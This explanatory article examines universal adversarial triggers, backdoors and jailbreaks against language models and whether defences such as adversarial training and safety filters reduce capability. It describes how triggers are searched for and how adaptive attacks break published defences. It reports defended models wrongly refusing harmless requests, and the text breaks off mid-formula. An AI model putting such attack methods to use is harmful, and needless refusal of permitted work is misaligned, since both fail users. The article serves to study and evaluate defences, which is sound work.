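# Does defending a model against a universal adversarial trigger make it less capable?

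## What is a universal trigger, and what counts as a defence against one?

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that makes a language model fail in a chosen way when someone adds it to almost any input. Tokens are the words, pieces of words or single characters that a model processes as units. Triggers are a type of adversarial attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most adversarial attacks are input-specific, so the attacker has to compute a new alteration for each input. An attacker computes a trigger only once and can then reuse it or post it online, where others can use it without technical skill or access to the model's internals.

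Developers can defend a model in several ways, all of which change how the model, or the system around it, treats its inputs. Nearly all of those inputs come from people who aren't attacking the model, so a defence may also reduce performance on ordinary tasks. Any such loss should be measured separately from the protection the defence provides.

### The trigger as an optimisation problem

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, gave the trigger its name and its mathematical form (NLP is natural language processing). They define it as the solution to a minimisation problem, which in simplified notation is:

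$$t^{*}=\arg\min_{t}\ \operatorname{E}_{x\in D}\big[\,L\big(f(t\oplus x),\,y^{*}\big)\big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is an ordinary input, such as a film review, and $t$ is a candidate token sequence. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two into one text, and $f(t\oplus x)$ is the model's output on that text. The attacker wants the output $y^{*}$, for instance "negative" for a clearly positive review. The loss $L$ shrinks as the model's output approaches $y^{*}$. $\operatorname{E}_{x\in D}$ averages that loss over inputs drawn from a collection $D$, such as all positive reviews, and $\arg\min$ gives the token sequence with the lowest average loss, which is the trigger $t^{*}$.

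A trigger is universal because the attacker chooses one trigger to minimise the average loss across all the texts. An input-specific attacker minimises the loss on one text at a time and can choose a different trigger for each. The definition doesn't guarantee that a universal trigger will work on any particular input, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack causes the intended failure.

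Wallace and colleagues find a trigger by starting with filler tokens and repeatedly swapping them for others that should lower the average loss. They choose the swaps using the model's gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. The search needs access to a model's internals, but using the finished trigger does not.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding one word to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs of SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, from 89.94% to 0.55%. A three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the researchers had barred the search from using words that express an opinion. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.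 In reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, triggers made it return the attacker's chosen phrase for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions.

The triggers also worked on models that had not been used to find them. Wallace and colleagues built their SNLI triggers using two models and tested them on a third, which lost slightly more accuracy on entailment pairs than the other two. When a trigger made for the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, was used on that model, 63% of its samples contained explicitly racist statements, compared with 58% for a version three times the size. Transfer was less consistent in reading comprehension. One trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model it was made for and 4.2% of the time on another, while a "why" trigger succeeded more often on that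 other model than on the one it was made for.

On SNLI, triggers work largely because of bias in the data. The best trigger words occur unusually often with one label in the dataset. Without running a search, the researchers put the words most closely tied to "contradiction" in front of entailment pairs, and one model's accuracy fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The model had learned to use such words as a shortcut to the label. This shortcut helps on ordinary test questions that share the same bias, so a defence that removes it may lower the test score even if the model now relies more on what the sentences mean.

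Word associations explained much less of the reading-comprehension results. For text generators, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose a geometric explanation in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* They suggest that a trigger's internal representation lies close to that of the text it is built to elicit. They tested only a handful of triggers on the smallest GPT-2, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. But if triggers exploit several weaknesses, a defence cannot rely on fixing just one of them.

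### From images to chat models

The idea began with pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2017, looked for one faint pattern $v$ that changes a classifier's label on most natural images. They set two conditions:

$$\|v\| \le \xi, \qquad \Pr\big[\,c(x+v)\neq c(x)\,\big]\ge r$$

Here $\xi$ caps the size of the pattern, $x$ is a random natural image, $c(x)$ is the label the classifier gives it, and $r$ is the smallest share of images whose label must change. Such patterns changed the label on 78% to 94% of fresh images across six networks, while moving no pixel value by more than 10 on images whose values reach about 250. On one network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random pattern of the same size changed 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by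 the boundaries between classes, which run in similar directions around many different images, so the same perturbation moves many images across them.

Unlike an image, text can't be changed too faintly to notice, so the attacker inserts new tokens in plain view. The early triggers were gibberish, which made them easy to spot. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, pointed out that the words of one well-known trigger had an average frequency of 14 in a standard set of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. They then built triggers that were slightly weaker but read more like English. One eight-word trigger cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%, while gibberish of the same length cut it to 2.85%. Human raters judged the new triggers natural 44% of the time, compared with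 23% for the gibberish and 83% for real text.

Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, turned out to be vulnerable too. When Subhash and colleagues attacked DistilBERT, a compact transformer, five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. In 2023, as Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make chat models agree to unsafe requests, rather than produce wrong labels as earlier triggers had.

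The word "universal" also took on a looser meaning with chat models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and extracts detailed harmful information. The approach can be a strategy that the attacker rewords for each question or automates with a program, rather than a fixed string. Sharma and colleagues work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They single out universal attacks because a non-expert who attempts a dangerous procedure needs correct answers to many separate questions and cannot tell which answers are wrong, so a trick that works only occasionally is of limited use.

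The industry has since begun to grade jailbreaks partly by breadth. Anthropic's draft severity scale from 2026 has four factors, one of which is the number of distinct tasks on which a technique works. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that also grades scope. Protection varies widely between developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in the same way. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

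Fixed triggers still matter, including some that don't affect any safeguard. Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, one of them a piece of trivia about cats, to the end of maths problems and gave these to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tried three sentences on each problem and counted an error if any of the three led to a wrong answer. Counted this way, the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. This overstates the effect of any one sentence, since individually the three multiplied R1's errors by 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0. R1's answers were also more than twice their usual length in 16.2% of cases, which takes more time and money even when the answer is right. Triggers like these lower capability directly, so a defence that worked could restore some of it.

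### Triggers and backdoors

Researchers also use the word "trigger" for a phrase that activates a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants by adding training examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever the phrase appears. Almost any phrase can serve as the trigger, because the training gives it its effect. With a universal adversarial trigger, the attacker finds a phrase to which a finished model is already vulnerable, without tampering with its training.

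The two attackers therefore need different kinds of access. In *BadThink* (2025), a study of backdoors that make a model reason at needless length, the attacker needs access to fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to its use. In an experiment in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a planted sentence set off the unwanted behaviour in 95.9% of attempts on a poisoned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, but never on a clean version.

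Removing a backdoor can, in principle, return the model to what it was, because it erases only a link that the developer never wanted. An adversarial trigger may instead exploit something that the model learned from clean data and uses on ordinary inputs, as the SNLI words did, and removing that is more likely to make the model less capable.

### Where a defence can act

Blocking one known string hardly counts as a defence, because a model has many triggers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five perturbations for a single network just by shuffling the images used in their search, and the five had little in common numerically. A defence has to withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches for triggers that work against the defended model. Defenders can try to achieve this by changing the model's weights, altering the input, or putting a separate filter around the model.

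The usual way to harden a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is adversarial training, in which the developer adds attacked inputs to the training data and teaches the model to answer them correctly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried an early version on an image network. They gave each training image a 50% chance of carrying one of ten universal perturbations, trained for five more passes through the data, and then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. It changed the network's label on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before the retraining. After a second round the figure rose to 80.0%, and no later round did better than the first. Error on ordinary images rose slightly, which the researchers thought might be mild overfitting to the perturbed data.

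The same treatment helps text classifiers, but they do not fully recover. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, still below the roughly 90% that the undefended model scored on reviews with no trigger. A language model uses one set of weights for every task, so training it to ignore a trigger in film reviews may make it worse at arithmetic or French.

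A defender can clean the input before the model reads it, without changing the model's weights. For images, the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the Perturbation Rectifying Network, an extra network that tries to undo the perturbation first. For text, a defender might delete suspicious words or paraphrase the passage. The drawback is lost information. Deleting very rare words would have caught the gibberish triggers that Song and colleagues examined, but it would also remove surnames and drug names, and it would miss the more natural triggers that Song and colleagues created.

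A separate filter is a second model that reads the conversation and stops whatever looks dangerous, leaving the original model's weights and the text unchanged. Answers that get through are the same as before, but the filter requires extra computation and produces false positives, which are harmless requests that the defence blocks, refuses or diverts. Sharma and colleagues found that one such filter increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, have since reduced both, partly by screening all traffic with a filter that uses little computation and passing only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. A developer can also make false positives less disruptive with a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

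Developers partly choose how many false positives their filters produce. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around dangerous requests, where its filters also block requests that are probably fine. A wider margin stops more attacks but blocks more innocent users. Besides filtering, Anthropic trains the model itself for safety, controls who gets access, and monitors use afterwards, so the drawbacks of several defences can add up in a deployed system.

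### Why one defence could tax every task

Capability means performance on ordinary tasks, with no attack present. For a classifier, this is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs it classifies correctly. For a chat model, it covers everything people use the model for, including maths, programming and medical questions. A filter complicates the definition. The model behind it can still do everything it could before, but the service as a whole is less capable because users whose requests are blocked get no answer.

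A universal defence applies to every input, whatever the task. Defenders have reason to want one because they cannot know in advance which inputs contain a trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests in every million contain a trigger, and that a defence stops all 100 attacks but lowers accuracy on the remaining requests by one percentage point. It prevents 100 failures and causes about 10,000. Whether the defence is worth using depends on how serious those failures are, since one usable set of instructions for a chemical weapon could do far more harm than 10,000 mislabelled film reviews.

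The variety of tasks makes defences harder to design and test. A string of rare words in odd order suggests tampering in a film review, but it is normal in a poem, a chemical formula or a line of program code. A defence that treats all of these alike will either miss attacks on some tasks or harm performance on others, and a test on one task will not show which. As a sensible minimum, Arockiaraj and colleagues say that a defended model should keep acceptable accuracy on the original data, and that researchers should measure accuracy both with and without the trigger. They applied this only to sentiment analysis, which is enough for a model that only sorts reviews, but a chat model could pass the same check and still have become worse at chemistry.

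## What measurements would show that a defence costs capability?

Comparing the defended model with the original on ordinary tasks shows whether it has become less capable. If the defence involved further training, the experiment also needs a control, a copy of the original given the same amount of further training on harmless data, because any further training changes a model. If the control gets worse by as much as the defended model, the extra training is more likely to be the cause than the defence. A filter outside the model involves no retraining, so comparing the system with the filter on and off is enough.

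Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used such a control in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, which tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They collected jailbreak prompts that sometimes worked on the model and trained it to respond as it had when the prompts failed. The original model refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts, the control 4.7% and the defended model 32.0%, so almost all of the increase came from the defence. On harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks, the original refused 22.4%, the control 32.4% and the defended model 83.8%, so harmless training alone would probably have caused about ten of the 61 percentage points of increase.

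The original has to stay in the comparison as well. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, criticise studies that compare a defended model only with a version trained on clean data, since both may be equally poor. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model has to process.)

Researchers should test all three models on the same tasks in three forms: clean, with the old trigger attached, and under an adaptive attack. Scores on the clean tasks show how much capability the defence removes. Scores with the old trigger show whether the defence works as designed, and scores under the adaptive attack show whether that protection lasts. For the adaptive attack, researchers should search for a new trigger against each model with the same amount of compute, then test that trigger on inputs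 not used in the search.

On the attacked tasks, researchers should record both whether the attack succeeded and whether the model still did the task. A model that refuses every input containing a trigger has an attack success rate of zero, but its robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still gets right under the strongest attack of a stated kind, is also zero. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research, that a defence can score as robust by always giving safe but uninformative answers. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, reports attack success alongside performance on the intended task.

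### Why the attack has to adapt

Many published evaluations of defences use fixed lists of known attacks, and their results have been far too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including special prompts, retrained models and filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. One retrained model had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks and 96% under an adaptive attack.

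On a selection of the defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a competition collectively broke every one. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can't prove a defence robust, and that the most it can show is that a serious attempt to break it failed.

A loss of capability should be weighed against the protection the defence provides. Losing two points of accuracy may be worthwhile if the defence stops nearly all attacks, but not if an attacker can get through after an afternoon's work. The attacks used to test the defence should also match what its developer claims. If the developer claims only to stop universal triggers, the defence should be tested on newly found universal triggers, since an attacker who can tailor each input has an easier job. Moosavi-Dezfooli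 and colleagues tested their retrained image networks this way.

### Varying the strength of the defence

A single defended model can't establish a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because another version of the same defence might have been better on both. Researchers should build several versions, from mild to strict, and plot clean accuracy against robustness for each. With image classifiers, they can vary the size of the perturbation allowed in training. The versions that no other version beats on both measures form the Pareto front. If clean accuracy falls as robustness rises along the front, there is a trade-off for that method, though a better method could still achieve higher accuracy at every level of robustness.

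Gupta and colleagues report enough versions to plot a rough trade-off curve, with refusals of harmless prompts on one axis instead of lost accuracy. They trained on either the hardest half of their jailbreak prompts or a random half. The mixed versions alternated these with harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. This doubled the amount of training, so the mixed versions needed a separate control.

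| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success | Refusals, jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random prompts | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Control for mixed versions | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
| Hardest prompts, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
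| Random prompts, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

With or without mixing, the versions trained on the hardest prompts stop more attacks and refuse fewer plain harmless prompts than those trained on random prompts. On jailbreak-like prompts, each version that stops more attacks also refuses more, so all four defended versions lie on the Pareto front. Whether training on random prompts looks like a mistake therefore depends on which prompts researchers use to measure refusals. The attacks came from a fixed set, so an adaptive attacker might change which versions lie on the front.

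### Four kinds of loss

A defence can make a system less useful to a harmless user in four ways. The model may answer incorrectly or refuse to answer, the system may pass the request to a weaker model, or a good answer may take more time and computation. These problems have different remedies, and a single score doesn't distinguish between them.

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences and found that the size of the loss depended heavily on what they measured. One retraining method lowered Llama 3's score on multiple-choice questions from 66% to 62%. It also raised the model's rate of wrongful refusals from 19% to 95% on a set of prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't, such as how to kill a mosquito. Two defences that add text to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77% to 82%, but defences of this type also made its reasoning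 34% longer on average, which adds time and expense.

Mai and colleagues also combine accuracy, resistance to attack and false refusals into one index. SafeUnlearn, a method that trains a model to forget harmful knowledge, scored 0.65 on this index, slightly above the 0.63 for no defence. Yet it raised false refusals from 7% to 42% on one of the two models trained with it.

It is often possible to separate the losses with simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of harmless questions correctly. A filter lets 90% of them through, sends 6% to a weaker model that gets 60% right, and blocks the other 4%. If the flagged questions are no harder than the rest, the system's accuracy is:

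$$0.90\times 80\% + 0.06\times 60\% + 0.04\times 0\% = 75.6\%$$

Of the 4.4 points lost, 3.2 come from refusals (4% of 80) and 1.2 from the fallback (6% of the 20-point gap between the models). Researchers need to record which model answered each question to do this calculation, because a fallback makes the benchmark score a blend of two models' scores.

Time and computing use need to be measured separately, because a test that records only right and wrong answers does not detect added delay. Xu and colleagues measured the extra tokens, memory and time that five defences used. The added delay ranged from 0.21 seconds for a retrained model to 29.68 seconds for a system that rewrites each of the model's answers.

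### What a multiple-choice score can miss

Researchers often check for lost capability with a broad multiple-choice test, which is easy to run and mark. But a defence tends to do the most damage in subjects close to the forbidden one, and a broad test has few questions on them. Mai and colleagues, for example, took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. If a defence against biological misuse made a model refuse all ten virology questions, its overall score would fall by at most 10 in 570, or 1.8 percentage points. A loss that small is easy to dismiss as noise, even though the model would be of little use to a virologist. The test should therefore include enough harmless questions on neighbouring subjects to score them separately.

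Short questions also understate the damage to long tasks, where small errors add up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming that a model has the same chance of getting each step right, whatever happened before. A model that gets 99% of steps right then has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, while one that gets 98% right has a 13% chance. A one-point drop in accuracy per step therefore cuts the success rate by almost two thirds. But the same paper finds that real models' accuracy changes over the course of a task and that they may correct their own mistakes, so researchers have to measure performance on long tasks directly.

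A model can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test after its essays have become vague or full of warnings, but open-ended writing is harder to mark. Researchers often ask a strong language model which of two answers is better, and report how often the defended model beats a reference model. If the reference is weak, good and mediocre models get similar scores. Jia and colleagues re-examined two prompt-injection defences that had appeared to preserve quality by this measure and found substantial losses on tasks with known answers, so a careful evaluation needs both kinds of test.

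An average can hide losses even on the questions a test includes. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did not change. But on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, accuracy fell by 19.7 points after a correction for chance, and gains on other questions made up the difference. The made-up words weren't a defence, but a defence that adds text to the prompt or retrains the model could also lower accuracy on some questions and raise it on others. Researchers can only find this by comparing the defended and undefended models question by question.

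### How many questions a test needs

Comparing the models question by question also makes a test far more sensitive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which in simplified form is:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^{2}\,\sigma^{2}}{\delta^{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the smallest drop the test should detect, in this case 0.01, or one percentage point. The two $z$ values set how reliable the test is. At the 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and equally good models will show a significant difference 5% of the time. At 80% power, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84, and the test will detect a real drop of size $\delta$ 80% of the time. The square of the sum of the two $z$ values is about 7.85. The variance of the difference between the two models' scores is $\sigma^{2}$.

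Suppose that both models answer the same questions and disagree on 6% of them. The original alone is right on 3.5% and the defended model alone on 2.5%, which makes a net drop of one point. The difference in score is 1 or −1 on 6% of the questions and 0 on the rest, so its variance is $0.06-0.01^{2}=0.0599$. A paired test then needs:

$$n=\frac{7.85\times 0.0599}{0.0001}\approx 4{,}700$$

If the researchers instead gave each model its own random sample of questions, they could not cancel out the difficulty of individual questions. At an accuracy of about 80%, each model's score on a question has a variance of $0.8\times 0.2=0.16$. The two variances add up to 0.32, and the test needs:

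$$n=\frac{7.85\times 0.32}{0.0001}\approx 25{,}100$$

The unpaired test requires 25,100 questions for each model, or about 50,200 answers to mark, compared with 9,400 in the paired test. The only extra work in pairing is keeping the individual results, and researchers who publish only averages lose this advantage.

Many tests are far too small to find a one-point drop. With 570 questions and the same 6% disagreement, a paired test can reliably detect only drops of about 2.9 points or more. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, a two-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In its re-analysis of a public model ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

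The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that on one such test the correct standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. With a standard error three times as large, the test needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

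Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model will answer some questions differently. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* first compares two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. If the method reports a difference there, it will also report false losses from a defence. Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

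Failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that a defence leaves capability intact. To support that claim, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the defended and undefended models answer the same 4,700 questions, and on 6% of them only one model is correct. The margin of error is then about plus or minus 0.7 points, so an observed drop of 0.2 points would rule out a loss of one point, but a drop of 0.5 would not.

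### Other ways to be misled

A finding that a defence doesn't reduce capability is only interesting if the same version of the defence stops attacks, since a defence that does nothing wouldn't reduce capability either. Mai and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text made up of improbable sequences of words. It left accuracy and false refusals unchanged on all seven models, but it also didn't reduce attack success, because the attacks read like normal text. The strength of the attack matters too, because a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

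Weak tests can also hide side effects. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines how 32 defended models changed on risks that their defences did not target, such as leaks of private data. Some increases in risk appeared when the researchers actively tried to extract data, but not when they asked direct questions. In four cases they also trained a control on harmless data with the same number of updates, and the control did not show the increase.

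A filter blocks requests that score above a threshold. If researchers choose that threshold after seeing the test results, they can pick the one that works best on those particular inputs, so they should set it using separate data. Jia and colleagues criticise studies that avoid choosing a threshold by reporting only AUC, which measures how well a filter ranks attacks above harmless inputs across all thresholds. A filter can rank inputs well and still block too many harmless ones at the threshold its developers use. Researchers should compare filters at the same false-positive rate.

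Developers can also train a defence on data that resembles the test used to measure its side effects. Gupta and colleagues mixed harmless prompts into training that came from the same collection as one of their two tests of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, but from a different part of it. For the version trained on random prompts, mixing cut refusals by 48.6 points on that test and by 34.5 points on the one from a different collection. In their other comparisons, the gap was smaller but always in the same direction. Mixing in harmless data is a sensible way to reduce refusals, but a test from an unrelated source gives a fairer picture of how much it helps.

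Differences in test scores sometimes come from how the answers are marked. In tests by Mai and colleagues, SafeUnlearn appeared to raise one model's accuracy from 18% to 50%, but most of the gain came from putting answers in the required format. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first measured attack success rates of 16.8% against Llama 3 and 40.8% against Llama 3.1. Their marking program searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it missed those with curly ones, which Llama 3.1 often used. When another language model marked the answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

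Niloy and Rahaman tested each defence on only 20 attack prompts per model and measured false positives on ten harmless prompts. A filter that blocks none of ten harmless prompts could still block about a quarter of harmless prompts in regular use. The best defence in their test was a reminder, placed before each request, to refuse harmful requests. It cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it made the models refuse. When Mai and colleagues tested a similar reminder on Llama 3, false refusals rose from 19% to 76%.

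## Why might robustness reduce accuracy at all?

Adversarial training usually lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, even though it adds correctly labelled examples, which should help. Researchers disagree about why. On some tasks, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, so no amount of data or computing power can remove the trade-off. On others, such a classifier exists, but training fails to find it because there is too little data, the model is too small or the training method is poor. Better methods could then shrink or remove the trade-off. Almost all of this work is on image classifiers under input-specific attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about universal triggers.

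### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task on which they could prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. A classifier has to work out a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from $d+1$ numbers called features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(\eta y,\,1)$$

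The strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. The other $d$ features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so it is only slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. One weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

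Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. Moving each weak feature 0.06 away from the label centres it on $-0.03y$ instead of $0.03y$, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The direction of the shift depends on the label, so one perturbation shared by all inputs could not do this. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone still scores 95%.

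Other classifiers could combine the features in more elaborate ways, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to all of them:

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy}\ \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has $\delta=0.01$, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier can achieve using the strong feature alone. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points.

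### Why the limit holds

The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature points to one label and the weak features, taken together, point to the other. This happens on the 5% of clean inputs where the strong feature is wrong, and on the 95% of attacked inputs where it is right. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because the weak features shifted by the attack look exactly like natural ones from the other class.

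Let $\beta$ be the share of these conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature. On the remaining inputs all the evidence points the same way, and $\alpha$ is the share of them on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. Then:

$$\text{clean error}=p\,\alpha+(1-p)\,\beta,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=(1-p)\,\alpha+p\,\beta$$

A clean error of at most 1% requires $0.05\beta\le 0.01$, so $\beta$ can be at most 20%. Under attack, conflicts make up 95% of inputs and the classifier gets at most 20% of them right, so they contribute at most $0.95\times 0.20=19\%$ to its accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ doesn't help, because each 0.05 it adds to accuracy under attack adds 0.95 to the clean error.

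The limit holds even with unlimited training data. But it depends on how Tsipras and colleagues set up the task, in which no feature is both fully reliable and hard to disturb, and the attacker can move the weak features just far enough to make one class look like the other. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack.

With a slightly larger $\eta$, adversarial training in this example also lowers clean accuracy by only about five points while raising robust accuracy by more than 90. Ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

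Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism when they trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the digit, whereas adversarial training used only the strongly correlated ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was also robust. As they let it use less correlated pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

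The trigger words on SNLI had a similar role, since they helped on ordinary test questions but an attacker could also insert them. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy by identifying which signals cause the right answer and discarding only those that merely accompany it. That might help with SNLI, where the trigger words predict the answer only because of how the dataset was made, but it would not help in the invented task, where the weak features are as genuine as the strong one.

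Tsipras and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to measure how the loss of accuracy grows with the size of the attack. The limits below are the most the attack can change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Largest change allowed | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
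|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%, and protecting it against the largest of these changes lowered that by 12.6 points. Training on an even mix of clean and attacked images reduced the drop to 7.5 points but also lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1, adversarial training left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.36% compared with 99.31% for the ordinary network. These experiments show that the drop is real for the networks tested, but not whether some other network would have avoided it.

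### Splitting robust error in two

A classifier can fail under attack for two reasons. It may have got the clean input wrong already, or it may have got it right but with the input so close to the boundary between classes that a small change pushes it across. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

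Here $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the error rate under attack, $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the error rate on clean inputs, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error, the share of inputs the classifier gets right when they are clean but wrong under attack. The equation holds for any classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since $R_{\text{nat}}$ and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ could both be zero.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a classifier's error on clean points and its error under attack can't both be zero. They cut the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\epsilon$ and assign the strips alternately to two classes. An attacker who can move a point by $\epsilon$ can always push it into a strip of the other class. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean points but misclassifies every attacked one. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, attacked or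 not, and no classifier has a lower error under attack. As in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the trade-off is unavoidable because the attacker can make members of one class look like members of the other.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises:

$$\operatorname{E}\Big[\,\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

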